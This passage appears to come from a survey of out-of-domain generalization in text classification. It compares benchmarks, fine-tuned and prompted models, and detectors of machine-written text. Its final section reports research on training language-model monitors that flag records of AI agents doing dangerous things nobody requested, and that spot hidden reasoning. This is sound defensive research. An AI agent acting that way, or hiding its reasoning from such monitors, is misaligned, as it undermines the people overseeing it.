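Gupta and colleagues also wanted to know which popular out-of-domain tests were still difficult. They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test sets, then fine-tuned their 19 models on the training sets. They considered a pair solved if at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the out-of-domain test. Fourteen pairs met this standard.

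The following table shows some of the solved and unsolved combinations. Each row gives the model that lost the least accuracy:

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | In-distribution | Out-of-domain | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | T5-11B | 96.0 | 95.3 | Yes |
| IMDb | SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 91.4 | 91.1 | Yes |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.5 | 90.2 | Yes |
| Yelp | IMDb | T5-3B | 98.6 | 94.8 | No |
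| IMDb | Tweets | OPT-125M | 89.1 | 81.3 | No |
| MultiNLI | DNLI | GPT-2 | 81.7 | 66.9 | No |

An LSTM lost 26 points between IMDb and SST-2 in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. DeBERTa lost almost nothing on the same pair, so a new training method can't show much improvement there. Gupta and colleagues point out that GLUE-X still relies on SNLI and MultiNLI's mismatched set, which models trained on MultiNLI now handle well. It leaves out DNLI, a set of dialogue-based sentence pairs that still gives those models trouble.

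The 3-point rule uses source drop, so a high in-distribution score makes it harder to meet. The model trained on Yelp scored only half a point lower on IMDb than the one trained on SST-2, but the Yelp-to-IMDb combination counts as unsolved because the model had scored 98.6% on Yelp. Ranking models by how little accuracy they lose can also make weak ones look better than they are. GPT-2 lost the least on DNLI, but its in-distribution accuracy was about ten points below T5-11B's, so T5-11B could have lost more on DNLI and still been more accurate.

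Most combinations for checking claims against evidence and recognising paraphrases remained unsolved, as did several entailment challenge sets. Among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, the best scores on ANLI's three increasingly difficult rounds were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. On HANS, the best model scored 98.9% on pairs that rearrange the premise's words, but no model scored above 71.2% on either of the two narrower versions of the word-overlap shortcut.

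### Entailment tests for large models

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped reporting scores on entailment tests. To find out whether these tests were still useful, Madaan and colleagues gave five of them to six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 7 to 405 billion parameters. These were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

Without worked examples, the models did poorly on every test except αNLI. A single example helped a lot, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. An entailment score for a base model therefore means little unless the number of examples in the prompt is known. With enough examples, larger models still scored higher than smaller ones on four of the tests. The exception was αNLI, where the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one, which scored about 85%. No model exceeded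 70% on the hardest round of ANLI.

High scores on MultiNLI are harder to interpret, because many of the remaining answers marked wrong may be defensible. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 examples on which the largest Llama's answer was marked wrong, and found all of them open to interpretation. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. MultiNLI's label is neutral. The model answered entailment, as did 66 of 100 people who labelled the pair for a dataset called ChaosNLI. If the 40 examples were a random sample, plain mistakes could still make up as much as 7% of the model's answers marked wrong.

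ChaosNLI contains 100 human labels for each of about 1,500 MultiNLI pairs. The majority label differs from the official one in 32% of the pairs. Switching to the majority labels raised the largest Llama's accuracy on these pairs from 64.0% to 69.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 57.7% to 67.5%. These pairs are harder than average, so the official labels are probably more reliable in MultiNLI as a whole. Even so, a gap of a few points between two strong models may reflect how well each predicts the crowd workers' choices rather than how well it recognizes entailment.

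### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

In 2023 and 2024, two large comparisons found that fine-tuned classifiers usually did better in their own domain and prompted language models often did better elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues compared T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews or MultiNLI, with GPT-3.5-turbo, which saw only a few examples from the same source:

| Test set | T5-large, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted |
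|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| SST | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Tweets | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 77.2 |
| MultiNLI (in-distribution) | 89.4 | 68.1 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 49.5 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 49.5 |

The prompted model gained most on DynaSent, whose creators, like ANLI's, looked for examples that fooled earlier models. A fine-tuned model that shares the weaknesses of those earlier models is at a disadvantage on both tests. On ContractNLI, GPT-3.5-turbo scored only about three points higher than a program that always gives the same answer.

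The examples in the prompt seem to have made little difference to sentiment classification. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 77.2% on DynaSent with Amazon examples, 79.1% with DynaSent examples and 74.5% with none. On tweets and SST, it did best with no examples.

Calderon and colleagues tested shifts between ordinary domains, such as different product categories, instead of choosing difficult targets. In sentiment classification, GPT-4 scored 95.2 when the examples in its prompt came from the test domain and 94.7 when they came from another domain, while the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where the model must also find the features being judged, the fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 and GPT-4 from 51.0 to 47.9. GPT-4's drop was much smaller, but the two models scored almost the same in the new domain. Entailment was an exception, because the fine-tuned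 model stayed ahead of GPT-4 even across genres. It scored 91.0 within a genre and 89.0 across genres, compared with GPT-4's 87.0 and 86.0. The habits that MultiNLI's crowd workers showed in every genre probably helped the fine-tuned model in both settings.

These comparisons don't show that fine-tuning makes a model worse in new domains, because the prompted models were also much larger and were trained on more text. The BOSS results include one model, T5-3B, both with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on Amazon reviews raised its score from 33.6% to 51.1% on DynaSent, from 34.3% to 50.9% on tweets and from 37.7% to 74.1% on SST. T5-3B was poor at following prompts, so fine-tuning could easily beat prompting here, but the result shows that model and method need to be compared separately.

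*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) tested small language models on six Italian medical datasets not used in their training. After fine-tuning, the models did better with no examples in the prompt than they had before with four. The gains were much smaller than on the datasets used for training, and the fine-tuned models still trailed Qwen3-32B, a larger model given only four examples.

Prompted models have also caught up with fine-tuned ones in some tasks with plenty of labelled data. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most language models given only instructions matched or beat a smaller model fine-tuned on a large sentiment dataset. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 were consistently worse. But fine-tuned models beat most of the prompted models at identifying a text's genre or topic. Genre and topic labels follow detailed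 guidelines that a model can learn more easily from labelled examples than from a short prompt, whereas "positive" and "negative" need little explanation.

Contamination could inflate the prompted models' scores in any comparison on public data. *Poodle* found a fine-tuned BERT competitive with a large language model on IMDb, even though BERT was given only the first 256 tokens of each review and the language model was given 1,024. It also cites a study by Pangakis and colleagues, which avoided contaminated tests and found that small models trained on human labels slightly outperformed GPT-4.

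Developers can combine a fine-tuned classifier with a large language model. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa sorted survey responses by topic, and GPT-3.5 handled those on which RoBERTa's confidence was below 50%. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for every response. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same design would work with a newer model. The design relies on the smaller model having low confidence when it is wrong, which may not hold in a new domain.

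### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text is a classifier with the labels "human" and "machine". In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained several detectors on HC3, a collection of answers written by people and by ChatGPT. They then tested the detectors on ELI5, which pairs answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with answers by Mistral-7B. They matched human and machine answers by length in both collections, so that a detector could not succeed by labelling every long answer as machine-written.

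The table's first three columns of figures give accuracy. The last column gives the AUROC on ELI5 after training on HC3. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | HC3 | ELI5 | ELI5, trained on ELI5 | AUROC on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 95.0 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 0.958 |
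| ELECTRA | 86.4 | 84.9 | 96.1 | 0.960 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 0.949 |
| RoBERTa | 96.8 | 79.7 | 96.5 | 0.974 |
| XGBoost on measures of style | 99.3 | 72.5 | 97.3 | 0.863 |
| DeBERTa | 88.9 | 57.3 | 77.9 | 0.876 |

DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 57.3%, nearly chance, but its AUROC was still 0.876. It usually gave machine texts higher scores than human ones, but nearly all its scores were above the cut-off of 0.5, and human answers averaged 0.85. Since it recognised practically every machine text, it must have mislabelled about 85% of the human answers. A higher cut-off would have corrected many of these errors, but choosing one requires some labelled texts from the new domain. RoBERTa had a milder version of the same problem, with the best AUROC of the six but only the fourth-best accuracy.

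The combined system in *Best of Both Worlds* would not have caught these errors, because it passes an answer to the larger model only when the detector's confidence is low, and here the detector labeled human answers as machine-written with high confidence.

Baidya and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa had adapted too closely to HC3's formal style. This is doubtful, because about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's. DeBERTa's average score across all human answers in HC3 was 0.22, so its average for the Reddit answers can't have been much above 0.32. Yet human answers from the same forum scored 0.85 in ELI5. The detector may have reacted to a difference in how the two collections were prepared, such as formatting. Its training may also have gone badly, since it reached only 77.9% on ELI5 even when trained on ELI5.

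The change of language model from ChatGPT to Mistral-7B better explains the errors of XGBoost, a program that combines many simple decision rules. XGBoost gave human answers in ELI5 an average score of 0.07, but it gave Mistral's answers an average of only 0.50 and missed roughly half of them. A single out-of-domain accuracy figure would not distinguish these errors, which leave machine texts undetected, from DeBERTa's, which lead to false accusations.

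Here, prompted language models had no advantage in the new domain. GPT-4o-mini, given only instructions, had an AUROC of 0.909 on ELI5, below four of the five fine-tuned transformers trained on HC3. Adding labelled examples made some smaller models worse, and Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC on HC3 fell from 0.730 to 0.503. None of these prompted models is close to the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

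### Training one model for several classification tasks

A language model can also be fine-tuned for classification and still take instructions from a prompt. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) studied how well this works when both the texts and the question differ between training and testing. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to answer a question about a text with a single token, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. One training set contained conversations labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The main test contained records of AI agents at work, labelled by whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody had asked for.

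Training on the cyberattack conversations gave 75% of the improvement that training on agent records gave. In other words, if A is the AUROC before training, B after training on the other task and C after training on the target task, then

(B − A) / (C − A) = 0.75.

The missing quarter corresponds to a target drop. Training on chemical attacks or film reviews transferred less well to the agent records. Training on film reviews did help on another test, spotting hidden reasoning, but Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the model's very poor calibration on that test before training. An improvement in a new domain therefore doesn't always mean that the model learned something relevant to it.

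Training on cyberattack conversations still helped when the training data included some agent records. Scores on the agent test were still rising when the conversations outnumbered the records by 14 to 1. The trained model did equally well when the researchers paraphrased the question or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, so its performance did not depend on one exact wording.

However, training on a single task also made models less responsive to the question. Martin and Roger found two forms of this problem. In the first, which they call overflowing, a model trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag chemical attacks and misinformation, even though it was asked only about cyberattacks. In the second, which they call sticking, they showed the model familiar kinds of conversation but asked, "is the user French?" The model kept answering "yes" for the harmful conversations,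 although it had answered the new question correctly before training.

Sticking resembles an entailment classifier's reliance on the hypothesis alone. The question never changed in training, so the conversation was always enough to find the label. An in-distribution test can't reveal sticking because it uses the same question. An out-of-domain test may miss it too. Martin and Roger saw no sticking on the agent records, which they explain by how different those were from the training conversations. A test for sticking has to keep the texts familiar and change the question, much as a contrast set keeps most of a text and changes the part that determines the label.

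Further training on general instructions largely removed both problems and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. When Martin and Roger shuffled the classification examples together with the general instruction data, much of the benefit of the classification training disappeared. Each classification example contributes a single token, so one experiment had about 3,000 classification tokens and some 800 million tokens of instruction data. The benefit remained when they did the classification training first, and giving the classification examples more weight also helped.
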